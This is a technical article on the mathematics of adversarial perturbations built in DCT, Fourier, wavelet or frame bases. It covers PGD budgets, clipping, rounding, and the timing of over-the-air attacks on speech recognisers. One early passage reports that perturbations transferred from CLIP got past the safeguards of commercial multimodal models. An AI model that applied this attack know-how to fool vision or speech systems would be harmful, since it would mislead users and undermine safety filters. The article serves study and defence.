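# Adversarial perturbations built in a chosen basis: which signal properties can be guaranteed

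## What does it mean to build an adversarial perturbation in another basis?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model err. For example, a faint pattern added to a photograph can make an image classifier report a different object, while people see the same photograph as before. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls the altered input an adversarial example and traces the idea to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an efficient way to make adversarial examples using the gradients of the attacked model. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner made them for sound, building waveforms that closely resemble an existing recording but that a speech recogniser transcribes as any text the attacker picks.

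Recent systems still have this weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used a standard method to compute perturbations on CLIP models, which are public and link images to text. The same perturbations misled commercial systems whose weights the researchers did not have, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make a system misidentify a person or allow a forbidden image, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

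Most attacks compute the change directly in the input domain, as changes to the pixels of an image or the samples of a recording. An attacker can also describe the change as a list of strengths for a set of waves (the basis), search over those strengths, and convert the result back. *AudioFool* (Fakih, Kanj and colleagues, 2023), a paper on speech recognition, makes the general claim that an attacker can choose a basis "that guarantees certain properties", so that every signal the search can reach has the wanted property without a penalty term to enforce it. Whether the claim holds depends on the property and on how the attack uses the basis.

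### Budgets and gradients

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x to get the altered input x + δ. To keep the change small, the attacker sets a budget, which is the largest size allowed for δ, and measures that size as a single number using a norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the three most common norms. L0 is the number of pixels or samples that change. L2 is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel or sample. An L∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice for images, lets every pixel change at once, each by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Carlini and Wagner add that none of these norms perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

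Within the budget, the attacker looks for the δ that most raises the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), and the usual reference for it is Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The gradient of the loss is a list with one slope per sample, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that sample rises. PGD takes a step uphill, returns to the allowed set, and repeats:

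xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π replaces any point outside the allowed set with the nearest point in the set. Under an L∞ budget ε, the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step moves every sample up or down by exactly α, and the projection limits each sample's total change to ±ε. Under an L2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient scaled to length one, and the projection shrinks δ back to length ε if it is longer.

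The loss surface has many peaks, so PGD might stop on a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found peaks that lay far apart but had nearly the same height. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. An attacker without access to the gradients can estimate them by querying the model many times, or compute δ on a different model and rely on transfer, which is when a perturbation computed on one model also works on another.

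### Patterns and their weights

A basis is a set of fixed patterns such that every signal can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weight on each pattern is that pattern's coefficient. A signal's raw samples are also coefficients, in the basis where each pattern has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

In an orthonormal basis, the patterns are mutually perpendicular and have length one. Each coefficient is therefore the sum of the sample-by-sample products of the signal and the corresponding pattern. Orthonormality also makes the L2 length of the coefficient list equal to that of the signal.

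| Pattern | Coefficient before | Coefficient after |
|---|---|---|
| ½(1, 1, 1, 1) | 7 | 7 |
| ½(1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| ½(1, −1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| ½(1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| Signal that results | (5, 3, 4, 2) | (5.5, 3.5, 3.5, 1.5) |

Adding 1 to the coefficient of ½(1, 1, −1, −1) raises the first two samples by ½ and lowers the last two by ½. This perturbation has an L0 of 1 and an L∞ of 1 when measured on coefficients, but an L0 of 4 and an L∞ of ½ when measured on samples. Only its L2 norm, which is 1, is the same in both. An L0 or L∞ budget is therefore ambiguous unless the attacker specifies whether it applies to coefficients or samples.

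Three families of patterns are common in this field. One is the set of waves used by the Fourier transform, which complete a whole number of cycles over the length of the signal. Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude, which is the strength of the wave, and a phase, which is how far the wave is shifted along the signal.

The patterns in the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression uses, are cosine waves that range from a flat line to rapid alternation. On an image, they look like increasingly fine stripes and checks. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) gives the value of pattern j at sample i as N cos(π(i + ½)j/d) for a signal of d samples. N is √(1/d) for the flat pattern and √(2/d) for all others, so that each pattern has length one. With four samples, the slowest wave after the flat one is roughly (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65), a smoothed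 version of ½(1, 1, −1, −1).

Wavelets are short ripples, each limited to one place and one range of frequencies. The simplest are the Haar wavelets, which are small steps such as (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, a wavelet that is nonzero only on the first two samples. *Trans-defense* (2025) describes how one round of the wavelet transform splits an image into a coarse version and three sets of fine detail.

Some attacks instead use a frame, a set of patterns that spans all signals but has more members than a basis needs. Many lists of weights then add up to the same signal, but the designer has more freedom in choosing the patterns, which can be, for instance, overlapping ripples at many positions, frequencies and angles.

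### From parameters to a perturbation

An attack in another basis searches over a list of parameters z and obtains the perturbation through a synthesis map g, so that δ = g(z). If z holds DCT coefficients, g is the inverse DCT, which adds up the weighted waves. The model still receives ordinary samples, x + g(z), and its gradient still comes as one slope per sample. The chain rule turns these into slopes for the parameters:

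∇L with respect to z = J(z)ᵀ · (∇L with respect to δ)

J(z), the Jacobian of g, is a table of how much each sample changes when each parameter changes slightly. For an orthonormal basis, the product on the right is the list of the gradient's coefficients in that basis. Guo and colleagues derive this for images, where the slopes for the DCT coefficients are the DCT of the pixel slopes. In the four-sample example, if the sample slopes are (0.8, 0.4, −0.2, −0.6), the slope for the coefficient of ½(1, 1, −1, −1) is ½(0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6) = 1.

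Switching to an orthonormal basis does not by itself help an attacker who can change every coefficient under an L2 budget, because a gradient step on the coefficients produces exactly the same perturbed signal as a gradient step on the samples. Guo and colleagues observe the same for random search, where drawing directions of a fixed length from the full set of DCT coefficients is identical to drawing them in pixel space.

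*Leveraging Information Consistency in Frequency and Spatial Domain for Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computes one gradient with respect to pixels and another with respect to DCT coefficients, converts the second back to pixels with the inverse DCT, and uses the places where the two signs agree to steer the attack. If the DCT is exactly orthonormal, the converted gradient equals the pixel gradient, so any disagreement would have to come from uneven scaling of the waves or from implementation details.

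### What people call a frequency-domain attack

The attacker must do more than switch to new coordinates to get a different perturbation. In the literature, "frequency-domain attack" refers to at least three kinds of attack, which support very different claims.

One way to build a perturbation in another basis is to keep some of its coefficients and fix the rest at zero. Guo and colleagues keep only the low-frequency DCT coefficients. When they keep one eighth of the frequencies in each direction, the search on a 224 by 224 colour image covers 2,352 coefficients instead of 150,528. *DFT-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in MRI Brain Imaging* (2024) describes a wavelet version of PGD that alters the low-frequency part of an image and recombines it with the original fine detail. In radio, the perturbations in *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) stay within the signal's own bandwidth, while those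 of four standard attacks spread over the whole band.

Many attacks that look like this one steer the search towards a band but don't keep the perturbation inside it. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which the attack transforms the altered image, masks some of its coefficients, transforms it back, and computes the gradient through that chain. The rest is ordinary PGD in pixel space. Under an L∞ budget, PGD takes the sign of the gradient, which brings back coefficients that the mask removed. For example, if the gradient consists only of the slow wave (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65), its signs are (1, 1, −1, −1), which contain the slow wave with weight 1.85 and the fastest of the four DCT waves with weight −0.77.

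Weighting the coefficients, by contrast, keeps them all available but makes some use up more of the budget than others. For example, the two slow patterns in the table above could have weight 1 and the two fast ones weight 4. If the weighted sum of squared coefficients can be at most 1, a slow coefficient alone can reach 1 and a fast one alone can reach ½. The allowed set changes from a ball to an ellipsoid. Kouni and colleagues build such a budget on a Gabor frame, whose patterns are waves under a sliding window. Patterns that overlap heavily with their neighbours count for less in their norm, so redundant patterns do not dominate the budget. The weights come from the geometry of the frame, not from data about vision or hearing.

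The remaining operation sends the parameters through a nonlinear map. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) uses an attack that multiplies the Fourier magnitudes of an image by one set of parameters, adds another set to the phases, transforms back, and adds a third set directly to the pixels. Changing a phase shifts a wave that is already in the image, so the effect depends on how strong that wave was. Shifting the phase of a wave of magnitude A by an angle ψ changes the wave by 2A·|sin(ψ/2)|, which rises to a peak at half a turn and falls back to zero at a full turn. The same parameters give a different perturbation on every image, and doubling them does not double the change, so a norm on z no longer gives the size of δ.

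Nonlinear maps need not involve frequency. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) defines the allowed set in general as all outputs g(z, x) with ‖z‖ ≤ ε, and makes g a neural network trained on pairs of images, such as one scene under two kinds of light. Fakih and colleagues similarly suggest a generator of bird sounds, where an attacker could search over the inputs to find the birdsong that most disturbs a speech recogniser. They present this as another choice of basis, but strictly it is not a basis, because such a generator cannot produce every signal and the sum of two of its outputs need not be another output. Their claim requires a synthesis map with the right set of outputs, and a basis is one convenient way to get it.

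The title of *AudioFool* also calls the attack "cross-domain", meaning that the search runs in one domain and the signal is represented in another. Elsewhere the word usually refers to datasets. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), for example, Naseer and colleagues trained a perturbation-generating network on paintings, comics or medical scans and then used it to fool classifiers of ordinary photographs. Their result concerns transfer between datasets and has no bearing on the choice of basis.

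### Guaranteed, encouraged or only measured

A property is guaranteed by construction if the synthesis map's output has it for every choice of parameters. Fakih and colleagues define a cost function that is zero for signals with the property and positive for all others, and require it to be zero at g(z) for every z. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner had already guaranteed by construction that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. They searched over a free variable w and set each altered pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1). Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel.

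A penalty discourages violations of a property without ruling them out. The attack adds a weighted term to its objective that grows with the violation, and the search settles where a larger violation would add more penalty than it gains in fooling the model. Amerehi and Healy handle the size of the perturbation this way, with a weight of 50,000 on the L2 distance between the original and the altered image. The weight sets no maximum size, and the final size can differ from one image to the next.

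Researchers check other properties only after the attack has finished. Kouni and colleagues report the structural similarity index (SSIM) of their images, a score of visual quality from 0 to 1, and their examples score better than those of two rival attacks. They also argue that norms built on Gabor patterns are closer to human perception than pixel norms are, which makes good scores plausible. But their budget does not limit SSIM, so the next image could score badly and still meet all of the attack's constraints.

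The projection in PGD also enforces its limit exactly, though Fakih and colleagues compare the synthesis map only with the penalty. If certain coefficients must be zero, an attacker can set them to zero after every step and reach the same perturbations as if those coefficients had never been parameters. Carlini and Wagner compared projection with a tanh formula that builds in the limits on pixel values, using images of handwritten digits. With one of their best objectives and randomly chosen target classes, both methods succeeded every time, with an average L2 change of 3.41 for projection and 3.47 for the tanh formula.

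The practical route depends on the property. For projection, the nearest point in the allowed set must be easy to compute. A synthesis map requires a differentiable formula whose output is always in the set. *AudioFool* uses a synthesis map for the form of the signal and projection for its power.

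## Which properties can a chosen basis guarantee exactly?

A basis can guarantee a property exactly, up to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, if the signals with that property form a subspace, which is a set closed under addition and scaling. An inverse DCT, like any synthesis map that adds up weighted patterns, produces such a set. For example, if two perturbations lie within a frequency band, so do their sum and either one at half strength. A basis can't guarantee a limit on single samples, because adding signals can exceed it. Two perturbations that each brighten a pixel by 6 grey levels respect a limit of 8, but their sum brightens it by 12. Every image file limits the values of single pixels, so an attacker usually has to enforce some of these limits after the search, and that step can undo what the basis guaranteed.

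### Length and gradient steps

The proof that an orthonormal basis preserves L2 length takes one line. Write a perturbation as δ = Σ cⱼbⱼ, where the b's are the patterns and the c's their coefficients. Multiplying out the squared length gives

‖δ‖² = Σⱼ Σₖ cⱼcₖ (bⱼ · bₖ) = Σⱼ cⱼ²

because bⱼ · bₖ, the sum of sample-by-sample products, is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise.

An attacker can use this to bound the size of a perturbation in advance. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) add or subtract one random pattern at a time, with a fixed step size ε, and keep the steps that lower the model's confidence in the right answer. They never use a pattern twice, so after T steps the perturbation is at most √T · ε long, whatever the basis. With their step size of 0.2, a hundred steps give a length of at most 2.

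The same algebra shows why a full change of basis changes nothing for a gradient search under an L2 budget. Put the patterns into the columns of a matrix B, so that δ = Bc. Orthonormality means that BᵀB is the identity matrix, and because a full basis has as many patterns as there are samples, BBᵀ is the identity too. If g is the list of sample slopes, the coefficient slopes are Bᵀg, which has the same length as g. A normalised step of size α on the coefficients, converted back to samples, is

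B(c + α Bᵀg/‖Bᵀg‖) = δ + α g/‖g‖

and this is the step that PGD takes on the samples. If the result is too long, the projection onto the L2 budget multiplies every entry by one number, which is the same in both domains. Two searches that start at the same point therefore visit the same perturbations all the way through. If the attacker keeps only some of the patterns, BBᵀ is no longer the identity. It becomes a filter that removes everything outside the chosen patterns, and the two searches usually part at the first step.

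Attacks that take the sign of the gradient depend on the basis. *A Quadratic Lens on Muon's Polar Update* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, gives a two-dimensional example in which the search must remove an error of (2, 1) and the loss depends only on the error's length. A sign step lowers both numbers by the same amount, and the best such step, 1.5, leaves (0.5, −0.5). In rotated coordinates where the same error is (√5, 0), one sign step removes it completely. Ordinary gradient descent needs one step in either case. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves more generally that a rule applying one fixed function to each gradient component separately is independent of the basis only if that function is linear.

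*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each slope by its recent size, also depends on the basis. Carlini and Wagner run their attacks with Adam. If someone moved their L2 attack to DCT coefficients and kept all of them, it could end at a different perturbation. The smallest successful perturbation would be the same as before, so any difference in the results would come from the optimiser.

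### What confinement does to a linear model

Suppose a model computes the score 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₄ and decides based on whether the score is above a threshold. The input's score is 2 above the threshold, so the attacker has to lower it by 2. A perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ, where w = (3, 1, 1, −1). For a given length, δ lowers the score most when it points directly opposite to w, so the smallest perturbation that works has length 2/‖w‖ = 2/√12 ≈ 0.58.

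In the basis of four-sample patterns from the earlier table, w has the coefficients (2, 2, 0, 2). Their length is again √12, so the minimum is again 0.58, and it is reached by the same signal, −(0.5, 0.17, 0.17, −0.17). The minimum changes only when the attacker leaves out some of the patterns, because then only the part of w that lies in the remaining patterns counts.

| Patterns allowed | Length of w within them | Smallest perturbation (L2) |
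|---|---|---|
| All four | 3.46 | 0.58 |
| ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and ½(1, 1, −1, −1) | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| ½(1, 1, 1, 1) only | 2 | 1.0 |
| ½(1, −1, −1, 1) only | 0 | none exists |

In the last row, the pattern raises and lowers the score by equal amounts. No strength makes it work.

*SmoothFool* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2019) uses the same reasoning to build smooth perturbations for image classifiers. It blurs w to get a smooth direction w̃, then moves along w̃ until the score crosses the threshold, which takes a step of (margin)/(w · w̃). The formula fails when w̃ is perpendicular to w, as in the last row of the table, and gives large steps when w is mostly fine detail, because blurring removes most of w.

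A deep network is nonlinear, and w is only its gradient at one point. The gradient changes as the input moves, so a pattern that had no effect at the start may gain one. Dabouei and colleagues therefore recompute the direction after every step. For a network, a zero slope on every allowed pattern leaves a gradient search with no direction to start in, but it does not prove that the attack must fail.

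### Every linear constraint

Confining a perturbation δ to a band is one example of a linear constraint, Aδ = 0, where each row of A is an equation that the samples of δ must satisfy. The solutions form a subspace. An attacker can compute an orthonormal basis for that subspace once and search over its coefficients, so every perturbation in the search satisfies every equation. Each independent equation reduces the dimension of the search by one.

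Many useful properties have this form:

- The perturbation leaves the average brightness or volume unchanged. The attacker drops the flat pattern.
- It leaves certain samples alone, for instance the first second of a recording.
- It changes the red, green and blue values of each pixel equally, so that it adds no colour.
- It repeats with a fixed period. A perturbation of 16,000 samples repeats every 1,600 samples if the attacker uses only the Fourier waves that complete 10, 20, 30 and so on cycles over its length, together with the flat one.

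An L2 budget is compatible with all of these properties. Projecting onto the budget only rescales the perturbation, which still satisfies Aδ = 0. An attacker can therefore enforce both a band limit and an L2 limit exactly, with no extra effort.

However, the meaning of "band" depends on the transform. The slowest non-flat DCT wave on four samples, (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65), has a single nonzero DCT coefficient. In the Fourier basis, its coefficient on the fastest wave, ½(1, −1, 1, −1), is 0.38, so about 15% of its energy (squared length) is at that frequency. The Fourier transform treats the signal as one cycle of a repeating sound, so this wave jumps from −0.65 back to 0.65 at each repeat. A defender who measures the perturbation with a Fourier transform will find energy at frequencies that a low-frequency DCT attack appears to exclude.

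### A limit for each sample

A basis can also cap the change to every single sample, but only through a limit on the coefficients, and the cap is usually far too strict. Let μ be the largest entry, ignoring sign, in any pattern of the basis. Pattern j then changes each sample by at most μ|cⱼ|, and adding up the patterns gives

|δᵢ| ≤ μ · Σⱼ |cⱼ| for every sample i.

For images, each DCT pattern is the product of a vertical and a horizontal cosine wave, and the earlier DCT formula from Guo and colleagues gives each wave a factor of at most √(2/d). On a 224 by 224 image, μ is therefore 2/224, or about 0.009. If no pixel may change by more than 8/255, the absolute coefficients in each colour channel may add up to (8/255)/(2/224) ≈ 3.5. An attacker who uses a single pattern can give it a coefficient of about 3.5, so that its peaks just reach the pixel limit.

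With many waves, the bound leaves most of the pixel limit unused. Suppose the attacker spreads the total of 3.5 evenly over the 784 lowest-frequency waves of one colour channel. Each coefficient is then 0.0045, and the perturbation has an L2 length of about 0.13, while the pixel limit would allow 7.0. The typical pixel changes by about a seventh of a grey level. The bound is this strict because it allows for all 784 waves peaking at the same pixel with the same sign, which hardly ever happens. To use the full pixel limit, an attacker has to check the pixel values directly.

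The inequality also works in the other direction, so no coefficient exceeds μ times the sum of the absolute sample changes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, prove a version of this for the lowest Fourier frequency, with waves scaled so that μ = 1. They conclude that changing low frequencies tends to require more distortion in the image, so an attacker should prefer high frequencies. This does not follow from their proof, because every Fourier wave has entries of the same magnitude and the same inequality therefore holds at every frequency.

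### Frames preserve length only within a factor

Because the patterns of a frame overlap, the products of a signal with them generally differ in total energy from the signal. Kouni and colleagues give the standard condition, which holds for every signal x and frame patterns ψᵢ:

A‖x‖² ≤ Σᵢ |x · ψᵢ|² ≤ B‖x‖²

The positive numbers A and B are the frame bounds. For signals with two samples, the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 form a frame with A = 1 and B = 2. The signal (1, 1)/√2 has length 1, and its squared products add up to 2, because the first two patterns together contribute 1 and the third contributes another 1. The signal (1, −1)/√2 also has length 1, but its squared products add up to only 1, because it is perpendicular to the third pattern. If an attacker limits the list of products to length 1 and uses the full limit, the perturbation can have any length from 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 to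 1, depending on its direction. If A equals B, all lengths change by the same factor, which the attacker can divide out.

A search over the weights of a frame can also reach large weights that produce no perturbation. For example, these three patterns sum to the zero signal when weighted by (1, 1, −√2). Kouni and colleagues exclude such weights by allowing only those obtained by multiplying an actual signal by the frame.

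Setting a weight to zero in a frame also guarantees less than it does in a basis. If the pattern (0, 1) has zero weight, the other two can still produce every two-sample signal, including (0, 1) itself. A frame confines a perturbation to a band only if every pattern the attacker uses lies within the band.

### Clipping

The altered image must still have valid pixel values. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the usual last step is clipping, which replaces any value above 1 with 1 and any value below 0 with 0. Clipping can take the perturbation outside its chosen band, because it changes each pixel separately and the band depends on how pixels relate to each other.

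Suppose the attacker adds 0.1 times the slow DCT wave to the pixels (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The perturbation is (0.065, 0.027, −0.027, −0.065). The first pixel is already at its maximum, so clipping reduces its change to 0. This changes the perturbation's DCT coefficients from (0, 0.1, 0, 0) to (−0.033, 0.057, −0.033, −0.018), which puts 43% of the remaining energy outside the band.

Dabouei and colleagues observe that clipping spoils smooth perturbations at the edges and in the finely detailed areas of a photograph. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) points out that a pixel at the maximum can only stay the same or get darker, so clipping makes the perturbation's contours resemble those of the original image. Its experiments omit clipping for this reason.

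Clipping usually reduces the L2 length of a perturbation and can never increase it, because it only moves samples back towards their original values. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) shows how to compute the scale at which a perturbation has exactly the intended length after clipping. This restores the length but not the band, and the larger scale causes more clipping. Sparse attacks are especially sensitive to clipping because they make very large changes to a few pixels. *SparseFool* (2018) reports that clipping reduced the success rate of one such attack to 13%.

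Clipping can push a perturbation over a weighted budget even as it reduces the perturbation's total energy. Take the earlier ellipsoid budget, with weight 1 on the two slow patterns, weight 4 on the two fast ones and a limit of 1. The perturbation ½(1, 1, −1, −1) exactly meets the limit. If clipping sets its first sample to zero, its total energy falls, but some of the remaining energy moves into the more heavily weighted fast patterns, and the weighted sum rises to 1.125. Kouni and colleagues also clip after their search, so their weighted budget is guaranteed only before that step.

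### Rounding

An ordinary image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) uses a standard model of the rounding error: if the perturbation is large compared with one grey level, the error at each pixel is spread evenly between minus half a level and plus half a level, and is independent of the perturbation. Its average square is then Δ²/12, where Δ = 1/255 is the size of one level. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the error has a typical L2 length of

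√(150,528/12) / 255 = 112/255 ≈ 0.44.

The energy of independent errors spreads evenly over all the coefficients of an orthonormal basis, so if the attacker's band contains one in every 64 coefficients, about 98% of that energy falls outside the band.

Rounding matters more when the attack is weaker. A perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 has a length of 12.2, and rounding adds about 0.1% to its energy. For a perturbation of length 1, rounding error makes up about 16% of the total energy.

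Rounding can erase weaker perturbations completely. The original pixels are whole numbers, so if every change is below half a grey level, rounding restores the original image. With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, a perturbation on 150,528 values can have a length of up to 0.76 and still be erased. The evenly spread DCT perturbation, with a typical change of a seventh of a grey level, would lose nearly all of its changes. Rounding affects sound much less, because a common audio format has 65,536 levels rather than 256.

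*Walking on the Edge* measured the effect on an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation. Against a classifier of photographs, with 1,000 images and 100 iterations, every version of the attack succeeded on every image:

| When the attack rounds | Average L2 length |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.16 |
| Once, at the end | 1.43 |
| After every iteration | 0.32 |
| After every iteration, with steps adjusted for rounding | 0.28 |

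Frequent rounding works well because later steps can make up for the damage done by earlier rounding. In a band-limited attack, later steps could also restore the effect on the model, but each rounding would add energy outside the band.

Other repairs have the same limitation. Carlini and Wagner round at the end and, if rounding has weakened the attack, change one pixel value at a time until it works again. This never failed in their experiments, but a change to one pixel contains nearly every frequency, including those outside the band. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) considers several whole-number candidates for each pixel instead of only the nearest, so d candidates for each of n pixels give dⁿ possible images. An attacker could choose the one with the least energy outside the band.

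Sometimes no whole-number perturbation other than zero lies exactly in the band. In the slow four-sample DCT wave, for example, the outer samples are 1 + √2 times the inner ones. No two nonzero whole numbers have that ratio, so no nonzero whole-number perturbation can consist of this wave alone. By contrast, the blocky pattern ½(1, 1, −1, −1) with a coefficient of 2 grey levels becomes (1, 1, −1, −1), which rounding doesn't change. An attacker who needs an exact guarantee in the saved file therefore has a reason to choose patterns whose entries have simple ratios.

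### Meeting a band limit and a pixel limit together

Before rounding, a perturbation can satisfy both a band limit and limits on single pixels. An L∞ budget and the valid pixel range are easy to combine, since together they give each pixel one minimum and one maximum value. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that clipping to one and then the other, in either order, gives the nearest point that meets both. This two-step method does not work for a band limit and a pixel limit, because filtering changes the pixel values and clipping changes the frequencies.

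The standard method is to set all coefficients outside the band to zero, clip the pixels, and repeat both steps. The perturbations that satisfy each limit form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. Because both sets also contain the zero perturbation, the sequence approaches a perturbation that satisfies both limits, though not necessarily the one nearest to the starting perturbation. Dykstra's algorithm converges to the nearest one by storing the correction made by each projection and removing it before the next projection onto the same set. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses this algorithm for a different pair of constraints.

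When an attacker enforces limits in turn for a finite number of rounds, only the last limit enforced is certain to hold exactly. *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (Guesmi and Alouani, 2022) describes an attack in which each update filters the radio noise to the radar's band and then projects its amplitude. With the L∞ limit used in the experiments, the amplitude limit holds exactly and the band limit only approximately. With an L2 limit, the projection would only rescale the noise, so both limits would hold exactly.

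Radio engineers face the same problem in OFDM, which sends data on many frequencies at once and produces high peaks. *The Problem of Peak-to-Average Power Ratio in OFDM Systems* (2015) describes how clipping the peaks causes radiation outside the band and filtering makes the peaks grow again, so the two steps must be repeated many times. *Filtered Multi-Tone Spread Spectrum with Overlapping Subbands* (2025) mentions an alternative, adding a pulse of the opposite sign at each peak, shaped to stay within the band. Dabouei and colleagues do something similar for images. They mark the pixels that are out of range, blur the marks, subtract a multiple of the blurred marks, and repeat until every pixel is valid. Their blur weakens high frequencies without removing them, so the perturbation is smooth but not strictly band-limited. Replacing the blur with an exact filter would keep every correction,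 and therefore the final perturbation, within the band.

Shrinking is simpler and exact. The attacker multiplies the whole perturbation by the largest number, up to 1, that keeps every pixel valid. Scaling keeps the perturbation in its band, so the result meets both the band limit and the pixel limit. But the pixel with the least room sets the scale for all the others. If a pixel is already at its maximum of 1 and the perturbation would brighten it, the only valid scale is zero, which removes the perturbation entirely.

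On the same image, alternating projections can leave a nonzero perturbation where shrinking leaves none. The pixels are again (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the perturbation starts as 0.1 times the slow wave, but the band now also includes the flat pattern. Each round of alternation reduces the excess on the first pixel to about a third of its previous value, and the perturbation approaches (0, −0.014, −0.034, −0.048). This limit lies in the band, leaves the first pixel unchanged and has a length of 0.061, compared with 0.1 at the start. If the band contains only the slow wave, alternation also ends at zero, because any positive amount of that wave brightens the first pixel.

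An attacker can also add a linear constraint that leaves saturated pixels (those already at 0 or 1) unchanged. In a band of 784 patterns, 100 saturated pixels in a colour channel remove at most 100 dimensions, so at least 684 remain. Every other pixel can change in either direction, so shrinking a nonzero perturbation to fit the valid range never reduces it to zero. It may still be weak, because a pixel at 254 on the 0–255 scale can rise by only one grey level. If an overexposed sky saturates more pixels than the band has patterns, counting dimensions no longer guarantees that a nonzero perturbation exists.

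## Does frequency-domain construction free a speech attack from timing?

A perturbation that repeats with a fixed period satisfies a linear constraint, so a basis can guarantee the repetition exactly. Fakih and colleagues built AudioFool, an attack on speech recognisers, around such repetition because an attacker who plays a sound near someone's phone doesn't know when that person will speak. Repetition reduces the number of ways the perturbation and the speech can line up, but the attack still depends on timing. In the published experiments, the method's benefit depended heavily on the recogniser and on how loud the perturbation was.

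### The unknown delay

Many attacks on speech compute a perturbation for one recording and mix the two in software, so each sample of the perturbation is always added to the same sample of speech. An attacker who plays the perturbation into a room loses this control. Fakih and colleagues calculate that sound travelling ten metres arrives 233 samples late at 8,000 samples per second, and that moving the loudspeaker by about four centimetres changes the delay by one sample. The attacker also doesn't know when the user will speak, which makes the timing much more uncertain than the delay does.

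The usual answer is to train the perturbation on random delays. Gong, Ramos and colleagues (2019), in *AudiDoS*, rotated the perturbation by a random amount during training, moving samples from one end to the other. In 2020, Li, Wu and colleagues, in *AdvPulse*, used a perturbation of half a second and minimised

E[ L(f(x + shift(δ, τ)), t) + α‖δ‖₂ ]

where E is the average over recordings x and random delays τ. The loss L is small when the recogniser f gives the answer t that the attacker wants, and the second term penalises loud perturbations. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. It works for any distortion that an attacker can simulate, and Li and colleagues also used it for echoes and background noise.

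A high average success rate doesn't guarantee that an attack works at any particular delay, so Li and colleagues tested delays one millisecond apart. They mixed recordings of ten spoken commands with perturbations at these delays, producing 900,000 mixtures. The recogniser output the attacker's chosen command in 96.8% of them. The success rate was lowest, at 86.1%, for turning "stop" into "on". When they played the sounds through loudspeakers in an office and an apartment, without controlling the delays, the success rate was 89.9%.

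### Repeating a short pattern

Fakih and colleagues argue that sampling delays is neither sufficient nor efficient, and they build the repetition into the synthesis map instead. The attack searches over real numbers z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, one for each frequency. An inverse Fourier transform with every phase set to zero turns them into a pattern of N samples. Apart from scaling, sample n of the pattern is

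v[n] = Σₖ zₖ cos(2πkn/N)

so every wave has a peak at the first sample, or a trough if its z is negative. The map then repeats the pattern until it fills the recording.

They aim for tolerance to shifts within 30 milliseconds, roughly the delay over ten metres, but do not state the period that they used in the experiments. At 8,000 samples per second, 30 milliseconds is 240 samples. A pattern of that length can contain only tones 33 Hz apart, and the search has 121 free numbers in place of the 8,000 samples of a one-second recording. Shorter periods leave fewer alignments to worry about but also less to search over:

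| Period in samples | Duration | Spacing of tones | Free numbers | Possible alignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1 s | 1 Hz | 4,001 | 8,000 |
| 240 | 30 ms | 33 Hz | 121 | 240 |
| 16 | 2 ms | 500 Hz | 9 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.125 ms | no tones | 1 | 1 |

Only the case in the last row is completely independent of timing. A signal that stays the same under every shift must have all its samples equal, and a loudspeaker cannot play a constant signal. Any other repeating signal stays the same only when shifted by a whole number of periods.

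Smaller shifts can change the pattern completely. Moving it by half a period gives

cos(2πk(n + N/2)/N) = (−1)ᵏ cos(2πkn/N)

which turns every odd-numbered wave upside down and leaves the even-numbered ones alone. With a 240-sample period, this happens at a delay of 15 milliseconds, or about five metres of air. Fakih and colleagues report that their perturbations are strongest near 500 and 1,000 Hz. These would be waves 15 and 30, so the half-period shift reverses the first and not the second. A shift of only four samples, or 17 centimetres, reverses the 1,000 Hz wave.

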